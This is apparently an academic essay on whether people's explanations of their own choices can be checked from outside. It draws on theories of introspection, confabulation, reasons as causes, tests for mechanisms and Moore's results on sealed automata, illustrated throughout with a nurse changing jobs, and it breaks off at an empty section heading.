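# Can the Causes of Human Self-Explanations Be Checked from Outside?

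## The question and the ways a mind can be studied from outside

A self-explanation is someone's own account of why they did, chose, believed or felt something. People produce these accounts constantly and with little effort, and doctors, courts and social scientists rely on them. Most philosophers still hold that people know some of their own thoughts in a way that outsiders cannot share. Few now go as far as Descartes, who thought that nobody could be wrong about a thought they were having at that moment, as Carruthers (2011) recounts in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of...*. Psychologists have spent half a century testing the limits of this privileged access, and how it works, if it exists, remains an open question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, call introspection a foundational ability whose mechanism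 "is not well understood".

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which much later work builds on or attacks, opens with questions such as "Why did you take that job?" Suppose a nurse has moved to another hospital and says she went because the work there is more interesting. She may have taken the job because of the work, the pay, a shorter drive, a manager who made her laugh at the interview, or some mixture. Her answer also had a cause. She may have remembered weighing up the work, or she may have said what nurses who change jobs usually say. A further question is whether the causes of her choice played any part in producing her answer.

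Her answer can easily match the cause of her choice without depending on it. The work may really have tipped the decision, while her answer came from a general belief that people change jobs for more interesting work. She would then have said the same thing if the shorter drive had decided the matter. Someone who compared her answer with the true cause would find a match but still not know whether the cause had influenced the answer.

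### Four terms

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour or state. Knowing that better pay predicts job changes does not reveal the mechanism, because it leaves open what happened in the nurse between reading the offer and accepting it. One mechanism led her to sign, and another produced her explanation of why she accepted. The two may share some parts or almost none.

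An intervention changes one factor from outside while holding others fixed, to see what depends on it. To intervene on the length of her drive, someone could offer her the same job with a longer drive. The job has to stay the same because a different one would change too much else.

Introspective access is a way of learning about one's own mental states without observing one's behaviour or applying general theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: introspection concerns the mind, it concerns only one's own mind, and it concerns what is going on now or went on a moment ago. Many add that it must be direct, that it must detect a state that already existed, or that it requires a special act of reflection. The time condition is awkward for everyday "why" questions. If the nurse explains her move six months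 later, she is not introspecting on the decision, but at best remembering something she could have introspected at the time.

Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they doubt that people have access to the processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. So the nurse may know that she likes the new ward without having any special knowledge of what made her like it. These two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, saying that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That describes an intermediate step but doesn't explain how the uncle's name came to mind.

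People confabulate when they sincerely give an explanation without knowing that it is not based on the real cause. Some definitions require the explanation to be false, but Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounds, because a person without access to the relevant evidence can be right by accident. She still thinks that most confabulated explanations are false.

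Bortolotti also separates three situations that sound identical to a listener. Carried over to the nurse, they run as follows.

- She believed that the new work was more interesting, and the belief moved her, but the work is in fact the same. She is wrong about the hospital and right about herself, so she has not confabulated.
- The manager's charm moved her, and she sincerely names the work. She has confabulated, and she may come away with a new false belief about the hospital as well.
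- She hears "why" as a request to justify the move, and offers a good reason for taking such a job without claiming that it moved her. She may be wrong about the hospital here too, but she never tried to name a cause.

The last case makes research harder because "Why did you choose this?" can mean either "What caused your choice?" or "What justifies it?" An investigator who wants to know the cause has to make sure that people are answering the first question.

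### Watching, recording and intervening

Anyone other than the nurse has to study her from outside, and the methods for doing so differ in what they can establish.

Watching behaviour includes noting how long she hesitates, where she looks and what she says, as well as what she does. Observers who watch many of her choices can see which features of the options those choices correlate with, and can check her words against that pattern. For example, if she always takes the better-paid post, her claim that pay means little to her looks doubtful. A single job change shows almost nothing about such patterns, and even a long record is consistent with different internal processes leading to the same choices.

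*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that psychologists should treat speech as behaviour that a model of the mind has to account for, as they do reaction times or eye movements. Using reports as data requires at least a rough theory of how people produce them, just as weighing things requires a rough theory of the balance. The paper gives the example of someone who has just solved a problem. If she merely agrees that she used subgoals, she could be saying so without consulting any memory of the solution. But if she immediately names particular subgoals that fit both the problem and the other evidence of how she solved it, it is hard to see where she got them except from memory.

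Recording activity inside a brain or an artificial network can also show events that never appear in behaviour, and the order in which they happen. A recording might show that activity related to the length of the drive differed between the two offers before the nurse had decided, or that no such activity recurred when she explained her choice. But activity can accompany a choice without contributing to it. Researchers also have to work out what the activity represents, usually by relating it to what the person sees, does or says, so recording has some of the same uncertainty as watching behaviour.

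Intervening adds evidence about what depends on what. A researcher can change the circumstances, such as the salary in the offer, or change the brain activity itself. Changing the circumstances requires no knowledge of the brain and can show what a choice depended on, at least on average over many people. It is harder to show whether the explanation depends on the process behind the choice. If shortening the drive changes both the nurse's choice and her explanation, she may have noticed that she took the nearer job and inferred that the drive was the reason. Researchers also learn little about the steps between a cause and its effect by showing that one depends on the other, so recording is still useful for studying those steps.

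According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when a person's account and the outside evidence disagree, cognitive scientists would side with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence and treat the disagreement as an interesting fact about introspection. That policy is reasonable when a good model exists, but nobody has one for the nurse's career. A rival explanation has no authority merely because it comes from outside.

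### Where self-explanations might come from

One old idea is that part of the mind monitors the rest. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, a pain and the awareness of it are distinct states. When all goes well, the pain causes the awareness through a quick, simple process with little interference from the rest of thought.

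In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich describe how such a monitor could work. On their account, to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the way that beliefs are stored. They call this store the "belief box", by which they mean a functional role rather than a particular place in the brain. The monitor copies the representation, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that...", and stores the result as another belief. It does the same for desires and intentions, and none of this requires any knowledge of psychology.

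Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and they count finding the causes of one's behaviour as reasoning. For that, people draw on their theory of mind, the same body of knowledge about beliefs, desires and actions that they use to understand others. So even in the most detailed version of the monitoring proposal, the monitor can give the nurse the knowledge that she wants more interesting work, but she has to infer whether that is why she left.

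If there is a separate monitor, injury or illness should be able to damage it and the theory of mind independently. Some people should report their own beliefs well but understand other people badly, and others the reverse. Nichols and Stich suggest that autism and schizophrenia may be examples of these two patterns, though Carruthers, who denies that there is a monitor, cites studies of the same conditions as evidence for his own view. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has raised a different difficulty. A state is a belief rather than a desire because of how it interacts with other states, and a simple copying device has no obvious way to detect those interactions or the strength of a desire. Nichols and Stich allow that there may be several monitors. Having one for each kind of state might help explain how people tell their beliefs from their desires, but it would not explain how they know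 how strong a desire is.

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report the information they are attending to, which is held briefly in short-term memory. Some of it is already in words, but images and feelings have to be put into words first. When people are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found to this kind of inference. They note that people's motives and reasons are often not directly available, or not available at all.

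On this proposal, accuracy should increase with attention and decrease with delay. The nurse should report her thinking accurately if she thinks aloud while comparing the two offers. She should be less accurate if she is asked months later, if the question is general ("how do you choose jobs?"), or if she has made this kind of decision so often that its steps have become automatic. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a monitor that copies stored beliefs, since a belief can be stored for years without anyone attending to it. But even a perfect record of what she attended to would not be a record of what caused her choice. She might have thought about the work all evening and still chosen because of the salary.

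Nisbett and Wilson hold that people explain themselves by judging how plausible it is that a given cause would produce a given effect, without consulting any record of the process. Some of these judgments rest on explicit rules of a culture ("I stopped because the light changed"), and others on assumptions that its members pick up without stating them. People may also have noticed that two things tend to go together. Where none of this helps, they look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party says that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then quickly checked that his worst enemies were not there.

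The nurse should therefore explain her choice about as well as a stranger from the same culture who has heard only a description of it, and should make the same mistakes. Both should identify the real cause when it is conspicuous and plausible, and miss it when it seems too trivial to matter, such as the order in which she read the offers. Nisbett and Wilson support this with experiments in which they knew the real cause because they had introduced it themselves. They allow that a person may sometimes have an advantage over strangers. She may know of an odd reaction of her own that they could not guess, belong to a group with different theories, or know what she was attending to and intending. They attribute all such advantages to private facts rather than to observing the mental process itself.

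On the last proposal, self-explanation is a special case of understanding other people. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often infer their attitudes from their own conduct, as an observer would. Greenwald (1975) quotes his restriction that people do this only to the extent that their "internal cues" are weak or ambiguous. This restriction makes it possible to test Bem's account against the theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. If experimenters remind someone of her original attitude before asking for her present one, her recent conduct should sway her less on Bem's account. On the dissonance account, the reminder should sharpen the conflict, and her attitude should shift more.

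Carruthers drops Bem's restriction and adds a mechanism, a single "mindreading" faculty that attributes thoughts to oneself and to others using only sensory material. For oneself, that material includes inner speech and mental images as well as visible behaviour. The nurse hears herself say inwardly "I need a change" and interprets the remark much as she would a friend's. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Opacity of Mind*, his 2011 book developing the theory, calls Carruthers the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in principle the same way they find out about others. The idea of an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which came from work with split-brain patients, is closely related.

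Carruthers suggests that self-knowledge does not feel like interpretation because the mindreading faculty contains a shortcut: if someone thinks that she is in a certain state, then she is in it. Doubt can lead her to reconsider how she interpreted another person's remark, but the shortcut stops her from reconsidering how she interpreted her own, so she keeps her first interpretation.

Nichols and Stich object to the theory that people learn their own minds from outward behaviour alone, since someone can sit still, show nothing, and report in detail what she is thinking. Carruthers can answer that she has plenty of inner speech and imagery to interpret. A commentator on his essay objects that to treat the inner sentence "fees should not rise" as evidence of a belief, a person would need grounds for thinking that her inner sentences usually match her beliefs, and it is hard to see how she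 could have checked that without some other access to the beliefs. This objection has force if the interpreting faculty must justify its conclusions, but much less if it only has to get them mostly right.

Carruthers claims that people know even their own beliefs and decisions through interpretation, whereas Nisbett and Wilson largely do not question people's access to these. If Carruthers is right, misleading sensory or behavioural cues should lead people to misreport what they believe, as well as why they believe it. Anyone who loses the ability to attribute beliefs to others should also lose normal knowledge of their own beliefs, but a separate mechanism for monitoring one's own mind would allow them to keep it.

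### Mixed accounts, and why accuracy is not enough

Most of these authors already combine more than one process. Nichols and Stich need a theory of mind alongside their monitor, and Ericsson and Simon fall back on inference wherever attention left no trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it as obvious that people gain self-knowledge by more than one process. The usual combination is direct access and interpretation, and Carruthers fairly complains that nobody has given a principled account of when people use which. Without one, a defender can credit every correct report to access and blame every error on interpretation, so no result could count against the theory.

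Whether a report is accurate does not show which proposal is right. If the nurse correctly names pay as the cause, she could have reached that answer in several ways. A monitor may have registered her wish for money, and she inferred the rest. She may have remembered the salary figures, assumed that people generally move for better pay, or noticed that she kept turning back to the page with the salary on it. Errors are little better as evidence, since monitors can fail, memories can fade, theories can be wrong and cues can be misleading. The proposals differ over what makes reports better or worse, so the useful evidence comes from varying attention, delay, the plausibility of the cause and the available cues.

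Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter standard than accuracy. A report counts as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. If the nurse does no better than a stranger, her answer gives no reason to think she has special access to the causes of her choice. But if she does better, she may have observed the process, or she may just have known something the stranger did not, such as that she had spent the whole interview thinking about her rent.

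## What a mechanistic account of a self-explanation would have to show

When the nurse says that she changed hospitals because the work is more interesting, she may only be justifying the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. No discovery about the causes of her choice can refute her justification. But she may instead mean that the work was her motivating reason for going, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a claim about causes.

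### Reasons and causes

Many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts their view that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not present the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did the most to overturn this consensus, in a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

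According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The nurse wants interesting work and believes that the new post will provide it. But she could have this attitude and this belief and still take the post for some other reason. Davidson argues that the reason she acted on differs from the reasons she merely had in that it caused her action. He challenges anyone who rejects this causal view to give another account of the word "because".

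One objection to treating reasons as causes is that causes involve laws, and no law connects reasons with actions. People who receive the same threat, for example, do not all give in. Davidson replies that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A law must cover the case, but it may be stated in quite different terms. The laws behind human actions might sort events by neurological, chemical or physical properties. If so, we should not expect the brain events that led the nurse to sign to divide neatly into "pay" and "work".

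Another objection is that people usually know their reasons without observation or evidence, which is not how anyone learns about ordinary causes. Davidson accepts this but denies that it makes people infallible about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and can be mistaken about which motive led to the act.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) was one of Davidson's targets, thought that reasons and causes answer different questions. As Singh reconstructs her view in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person did not know she was doing the thing, if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of someone falling asleep, or if her answer merely gives evidence or a "mental cause", something she saw, heard, felt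 or imagined that produced the act. The nurse would be giving a mental cause if she said "The manager's laugh won me over". "I wanted more interesting work" gives a motive, which for Anscombe interprets the action by showing what made sense of it from the nurse's point of view. The motive might also cause the action, but that would not be what makes it her reason.

Anscombe's side can point to cases in which a desire causes the right action in the wrong way. Suppose the nurse wants the job so badly that her hand shakes, and she presses "accept" by accident while still reading the form. Her desire caused what it would justify, but she did not accept for that reason. Davidson himself says his conditions do not fully define acting for a reason. Such cases show that causation is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Davidson's challenge is also hard to meet on Anscombe's terms, because the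 nurse may think that both the pay and the work make sense of her move.

### Commitments and useful fictions

The philosopher Richard Moran holds that a person often answers a question about her own mind by making up her mind. If someone asks the nurse whether she believes the new ward is better run, she normally thinks about the ward, not herself, and her answer commits her to a view of it. "I went because the work matters more to me" can likewise express what she endorses.

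*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) assumes that people often invent their reasons afterwards, and asks how this benefits them. Instincts, habits and social norms can influence behaviour without involving beliefs and desires, but they tend to be useful because evolution or experience has shaped them. An infant who instinctively pulls back from an edge has no belief that heights are dangerous. If the infant works out which belief would have made the movement sensible, and then adopts it, the infant learns something true. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because the belief is worth having but did not produce the movement. Altay and Mercier (2020) reply that the data do not show that rationalising improves people's reasoning or decisions, and suggest that it protects their reputations. On either account, an explanation can benefit the person who gives it without naming the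 real cause.

Cushman's proposal also makes the timing of measurement a practical problem. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. So an investigator who measures the nurse's interest in the work after she has explained her move may find a strong, real preference that did not exist when she signed.

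Suppose the investigator establishes that pay decided the nurse's move, and that she would have gone just as readily to duller work. If Davidson is right, "I went because the work is more interesting" is false, however sincerely she says it. If Anscombe is right, the finding could refute an answer that names a mental cause, such as the manager's laugh, but not one that gives her motive, provided she really saw the move that way. Evidence that she had expected the work to be the same would count more strongly against her answer. On Moran's account, she may be wrong about the past and still mean what she says as a commitment, which she could honour or break when a duller and better-paid post comes up. On Cushman's account, the false story may still be a good one for her to adopt.

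Without first settling this dispute, investigators can ask people what made a difference to their choice and test only the answers that make a causal claim.

### The claim and the cause of the choice

To connect such an answer with the mechanism behind the choice, an investigator would have to do six things:

1. State exactly what the person is claiming.
2. Establish the cause of the choice without relying on her answer.
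3. Trace the process that produced the answer.
4. Show by intervention that the answer depends on the cause of the choice.
5. Rule out that an informed observer would do as well.
6. Show that the result holds for this person on this occasion.

Even a plainly causal claim can be vague. When the nurse says she moved "because of the work", she may mean that the work was one influence among several, that it was the strongest, or that she would have stayed where she was without it. Offering her the same post with duller work would test only the last of these. Davidson observes that what people later call *the* reason was often one of many considerations when they acted.

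The wording of the question also matters. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are descriptions of the same action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, someone who asks the nurse "Why did you leave your old ward short of staff?" may be asking her to explain something she never meant to do. If she then comes up with a reason, the wording of the question is part of the cause.

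Rolls (2021), in *Mind Causality*, recommends looking in the brain for the cause of the choice itself. He argues that actions can arise by several routes. The orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala assess rewards and punishments, the striatum supports habits, and a language-based system carries out explicit reasoning. Rolls suggests that the reasoning system has imperfect access to decisions made by the emotional system, and fills the gap with a plausible story. When the reasoning system makes the decision, its report should be more accurate, because the same system produces both. This hypothesis is useful because it predicts that the same person will explain some of her choices more accurately than others.

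Rolls goes further and says that when emotion contributes to a decision, we can know the real cause only by finding out which brain systems made the decision and what they computed. That seems too strong, since researchers can show that salary affects a choice by varying it in otherwise identical job offers, without any brain evidence. Brain evidence can also depend on the person's own reports without researchers noticing. If they identify "activity related to pay" by asking people when they were thinking about pay, that activity isn't independent evidence of whether people report those thoughts correctly.

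Rolls proposes three conditions for calling one event in the mind or brain the cause of another. The relation must hold up when tested by intervention, the cause must come before the effect on a timescale of about ten milliseconds, and both must be described at the same level. He adds the third condition because a thought and the brain activity that underlies it occur together, so in his view neither causes the other. Not everyone accepts this condition, but investigators can meet it by describing both the choice and the report as brain events, or both as psychological ones.

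### Finding the parts that produce the answer

While the nurse is answering, her brain is also doing many things unrelated to the answer. Philosophers of neuroscience usually start from a test in Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) to decide what belongs to a mechanism. Under this test, which Craver called mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part.

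Craver's example of blood flow shows why the test runs in both directions. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the task, so Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote this passage and explain why critics still think that the original test fails. An activity consists of what its parts do, so changing the activity already involves changing some of its parts, and nobody can change the activity first and then see whether the change spreads to them.

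In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich treat a mechanism's activity as a process with a beginning and an end. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a particular touch neuron takes part, researchers can touch the head and record whether the neuron responds as the worm retreats. They can also silence the neuron and see whether a touch still makes the worm retreat, or stimulate the neuron without touching the worm and see whether the worm retreats anyway. If the neuron passes all three tests, it lies causally between the touch and the retreat.

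Craver and colleagues add that the activity has to match across experiments. If a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts, but researchers make the worm turn by driving the neuron with a continuous train of pulses, they have not shown that the natural bursts would make it turn.

We can imagine the same experiments for the nurse. The process begins with the question "Why did you move?" and ends with her answer, "for the work". The candidate part is a memory of weighing up the work. Researchers would have to find that the question revives this memory as she answers, that suppressing the memory changes her answer, and that reviving it by other means leads her to mention the work. The memory revived by other means would also have to resemble the one the question normally brings back. Nobody can do all this for a complicated personal memory, but it gives an idea of how much evidence a claim about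 the source of her answer would need.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test treats the relation between a mechanism and its parts as ordinary causation. This matters little for self-explanation, where the question is whether a causal path leads from the choice to the answer. Their more important objection here is that a part may belong to the mechanism even if it fails the test, although any part that passes does belong. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of the kidneys. Both regulate body fluids, but removing one may leave that regulation unchanged because the other compensates. The same can happen with reasons. If the pay and the work would each have been enough to make the nurse move, removing either would not change the decision, even if both contributed to it.

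### Grounding and causal bypassing

Many parts of the brain could pass these tests without revealing anything about the nurse's self-knowledge. Silencing the areas that control speech, for instance, would stop her answer but would not show that it had anything to do with her decision. The account also has to show that her report is grounded, meaning that she gives it because the state or process it describes is present, and would give a different one if that state or process were different.

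The obvious test, changing the cause of a decision to see whether the person's report changes too, is inconclusive because the change can affect the report without acting through the decision.

Suppose a man at a quiz has to write down which city is further north, Rome or New York. A friend mutters "Rome, I think", which tips him towards Rome, and he writes that down. When someone asks why, he says, "Because my friend thought so." His explanation is accurate. In a diagram of this case, an arrow runs from the friend's remark to a shift in the man's opinion. Two more arrows run from that shift, one to his written answer and the other to his explanation. The explanation is grounded because it depends on the shift it describes.

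A rival diagram keeps the arrows from the remark to the shift and from the shift to the written answer, but its arrow to the explanation starts at the remark. The man remembers the remark and mentions it because it is the sort of thing that influences people. The shift in his opinion doesn't affect his explanation. Whichever diagram is right, both the written answer and the explanation would probably have been different if the friend had kept quiet, so an experiment that only adds or removes the remark can't distinguish between the diagrams. In 2025, language model researchers named this problem causal bypassing.

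To separate the two diagrams, experimenters would have to keep the remark the same and vary its effect. They could ask many people the question some weeks earlier, without a hint. Some would already favour Rome, so the friend's remark would make little difference to their answer, while others would switch because of it. If people mention the friend equally often in both groups, their explanations seem to depend on having heard the remark. If those who switched mention the friend more often, this is some evidence that the shift itself contributes. But it is not decisive, because people who remember that they always thought it was Rome can infer that the friend did not change their minds.

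Experimenters can also look for an intervention that has no obvious way to affect the report except by changing the state it describes. Suppose a woman drinks strong coffee that she believes is decaffeinated, becomes tense, and says that she feels tense. She can't be inferring her tension from what she knows about the drink, but caffeine may also make her heart race, and she may be inferring it from her heartbeat. Experiments that insert a concept into a language model's internal activity use the same strategy and raise a similar worry. Such tests are more convincing the better the experimenters know what else their intervention does.

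A report about a mental state can bypass that state if the speaker is responding directly to something in the outside world. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay mostly about language models, describes a creature trained to call out when it sees red. Its behaviour makes it hard to tell whether it is responding to a red apple or to its own experience of red. People who say what they are seeing or thinking about may likewise be describing the thing in front of them rather than their own mental state.

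A self-explanation can be grounded without introspective access. Suppose the nurse kept an honest diary while she was deciding, forgot most of it, and reads it before she answers. Her answer depends on what happened when she decided, and would have been different if she had decided on other grounds. But anyone who read the diary could give the same answer. One definition discussed in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* therefore also requires the link between the state and the report to run inside the system. Even an internal link would not show that she has the kind of monitor Nichols and Stich describe. On Carruthers's theory, she interprets her own inner speech, and her interpretation may also be grounded if that speech came from the process that produced her decision.

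### The informed observer

The observer control applies the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness. Experimenters give outsiders the public information the nurse had and ask them to guess why she, or someone in her position, made the choice. Nisbett and Bellows built an early experiment around this comparison.

Even if the outsiders are right as often as the nurses, the two groups may not know the same things. Suppose pay decided the matter for 60 of 100 nurses and the length of the drive for the other 40. An observer who always guesses pay is right 60 times. Suppose the nurses are also right 60 times, in 36 of the pay cases and 24 of the drive cases. They then name the drive in 60% of the cases where it was decisive (24 of 40) and in 40% of the cases where it was not (24 of 60). Their answers therefore give some information about the individual case, which the observer's constant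 guess cannot do. Experimenters have to compare the two groups case by case as well as in total.

If the nurses do better than the observers, experimenters can check whether private facts such as the nurses' rent explain the difference, by telling the observers those facts or by using close friends as observers. But they can't include a record of what a nurse said while thinking aloud, because it contains the reports whose origin is in question, and a tie would then no longer count against introspective access. Experimenters learn more by adding the private facts gradually and measuring how the nurses' advantage changes.

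The observer control and the test for grounding can give different results. A nurse whose answer depends on a memory of her decision may do no better than a stranger if her reasons were completely typical. Another nurse may do much better than a stranger by relying on facts about her life that played no part in her decision.

### One person on one occasion

Most experiments compare groups, but a self-explanation is about one person's choice. Suppose researchers offer 200 nurses the same job, randomly assigning 100 a short drive and 100 a long one. Seventy accept the job with the short drive and 50 accept it with the long drive, so the drive clearly matters. But if nobody prefers a long drive, the best estimate is that about 50 of the 70 would have accepted either way. A nurse among the 70 who says "the drive made no difference to me" is therefore more likely to be right than wrong. The experiment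 shows that the drive influenced the group, but not which nurses, if any, are mistaken when they deny its influence.

Davidson's broken window shows that we can know the cause of a single event. But the witness there sees the rock fly and the glass shatter, and sees no rival cause. The nurse's decision had several plausible causes and took place out of view. Researchers can learn more about one person by having her make many similar choices while they vary the options. This works better for meals or small bets than for changes of job, and her answers to earlier questions may influence her later choices. Recording the process during a single decision could also help, if researchers already knew from interventions what the recorded activity does.

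### The same burden for a charge of confabulation

The claim that the nurse confabulated is also a claim about what caused her answer, and it has to meet the same requirements as the claim that she has introspective access. An influence she failed to mention is not enough to show confabulation. If the drive and the work both contributed and she named only the work, her answer is incomplete but may still be accurate and grounded. A false answer is not enough either, because she could have reached it from a correct memory of thinking about the work or from a guess about why nurses usually move.

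The critic also has to show that her answer was not based on the real cause. A failed test does not show this when several processes can do the same job, as with the kidneys. The critic could make a much better case by showing that she gives the same answer when the cause of her choice changes, and that something else, such as a general belief about nurses, predicts both her answer and her mistakes. Evidence that people in general confabulate would not prove that she did, and Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* disputes the strength of the general evidence about rationalisation. If investigators know neither what made the nurse move nor what produced her answer, they have no more grounds for calling it confabulation than for calling it self-knowledge.

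## Whether a hidden mechanism can be identified from what a system does

To decide whether the nurse confabulated, investigators need to know something about the process behind her choice. Suppose they could watch her for as long as they liked and ask her anything, but not look inside her head. Nobody can say exactly how much they could learn about a person this way, but mathematicians have worked out the answer for simple machines.

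### What a sealed box reveals

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) defines such a machine by a finite set of internal states hidden from the experimenter, a table giving the next state for each state and input, and an output for each state.

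Two boxes each have one button and one light. The light starts off, and each press toggles it. Box A does this by alternating between two internal states. Box B cycles through four, with the light off in the first and third and on in the second and fourth. Box B therefore keeps track of the number of presses modulo four, not just whether that number is odd or even, as Box A does. The lights would still match however many times the buttons were pressed, so the number of internal states cannot be identified from the boxes' behaviour.

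Behaviour does reveal something about the mechanism. If two states would respond identically to every future series of inputs, we can merge them. Calude and colleagues prove that merging all such states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Merging the first state of Box B with the third, and the second with the fourth, gives Box A. So someone who knew how the box would respond to every series of inputs could work out that Box A was the simplest design, but not whether the manufacturer had used it.

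Moore's theorem also limits what a finite experiment can show. Suppose someone presses the button 1,000 times and the light alternates throughout. A third box could do the same for 1,000 presses and then leave its light off for good. However long the experiment, some machine would produce the same results and then behave differently. So if any machine is possible, a finite experiment can't identify the machine or even determine its future behaviour.

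An experiment can reveal much more if the experimenter has some prior knowledge. Suppose she knows that the box has at most *n* states. After *n* presses it has been in *n* + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it must have been in some state twice. With only one button, it must repeat the same loop from then on. If the light has alternated so far, an even number of presses separates the two visits to that state, and the light will go on alternating. Four presses are therefore enough for a box with at most four states. Moore showed that finite experiments can also identify the behaviour of machines with more buttons, if the number of states has a known limit and every state can be reached from every other. The experimenter still couldn't tell Box A from Box B.

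An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to reveal. Suppose a box has a red button, a blue button and a light. The box starts in state P, Q or R, and the light comes on only in state S.

| Starting state | After pressing red | After pressing blue |
|---|---|---|
| P | P, light off | S, light on |
| Q | P, light off | P, light off |
| R | S, light on | P, light off |

If the experimenter presses red and the light stays off, the box started in P or Q. It is now in P either way, so no later test can show which. If she presses blue first, she may lose the ability to distinguish Q from R instead. With two copies of the box in the same starting state, she could press red on one and blue on the other. There is no second copy of the nurse, however, and asking her whether pay mattered may change the memory that a question about the work would have drawn on. Researchers can vary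 the order of the questions across many people, but they learn only about averages that way.

### Pictures, propositions and the time they take

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about what is in the mind of someone imagining a chessboard. Imagery theorists thought that the mind holds something spatial, like a picture. Their opponents thought that it holds propositions, abstract statements about which piece is where, in the same format it uses for the meaning of sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which side was right.

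Critics of the picture theory had pointed out that images seem to come already interpreted. People can call up "my living room" without searching through a stack of mental pictures, and when they forget part of an image, they tend to lose something meaningful, such as a light fixture. Anderson answered with a deliberately crude picture theory that could explain both observations. Its images are grids of coloured dots, divided into overlapping pieces and linked to strings of words. The words let a person find the right picture, and the pieces tend to match meaningful parts of the scene, so forgetting a piece tends to remove something meaningful. He found the experiments that supposedly favoured pictures just as inconclusive, because a propositional theory could explain them too.

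The general argument is that a claim about how the mind stores something predicts nothing until the theorist adds a process that uses what is stored. A theorist who changes the format can then change the process to compensate. Suppose *f* translates each picture *x* into a list of propositions, without losing anything, so that the translation can be reversed. Let *T* be some operation on pictures, such as turning them upside down. A propositional theorist can then propose the operation

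*T\** = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹,

which turns the propositions back into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result into propositions again. Since *T\**(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*T*(*x*)), the two theories stay in step through any number of operations and predict the same answers. Anderson thought that considerations of simplicity and efficiency might still show whether people have separate codes for visual and verbal information. But he concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", nobody could establish whether a representation was pictorial or propositional.

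Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. This assumption could fail, for example, if a proposition specifies only that the black king is somewhere near the corner, while a grid of dots has to show it in a particular spot. Many pictures would correspond to one proposition, so the translation couldn't be reversed. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credence as image models just because it can account for the data supporting them.

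Response times can also help. As written, *T\** involves two translations that *T* does not need, so if those translations take time, the theories predict different response times. A propositional theorist could answer that the mind carries out *T\** directly and just as fast, but would then need to explain why those operations take the time they do.

The same reasoning applies to the nurse. Suppose she accepts a job only if it offers better pay and a short drive. She might check the drive first and turn down any job with a long one without looking at the pay, or she might check the pay first. She would accept the same jobs either way.

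| Offer | Decision | Checks if drive comes first | Checks if pay comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay, short drive | Accept | 2 | 2 |
| Better pay, long drive | Refuse | 1 | 2 |
| Worse pay, short drive | Refuse | 2 | 1 |
| Worse pay, long drive | Refuse | 1 | 1 |

Assuming each check takes about the same time, she should refuse the well-paid job with the long drive faster than the badly paid job nearby if she checks the drive first. If she checks the pay first, she should refuse the nearby job faster. This test would not work if she reads the whole offer before thinking about it, so researchers would have to rule that out separately, for instance by recording where she looks.

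### Whether she can see what outsiders cannot

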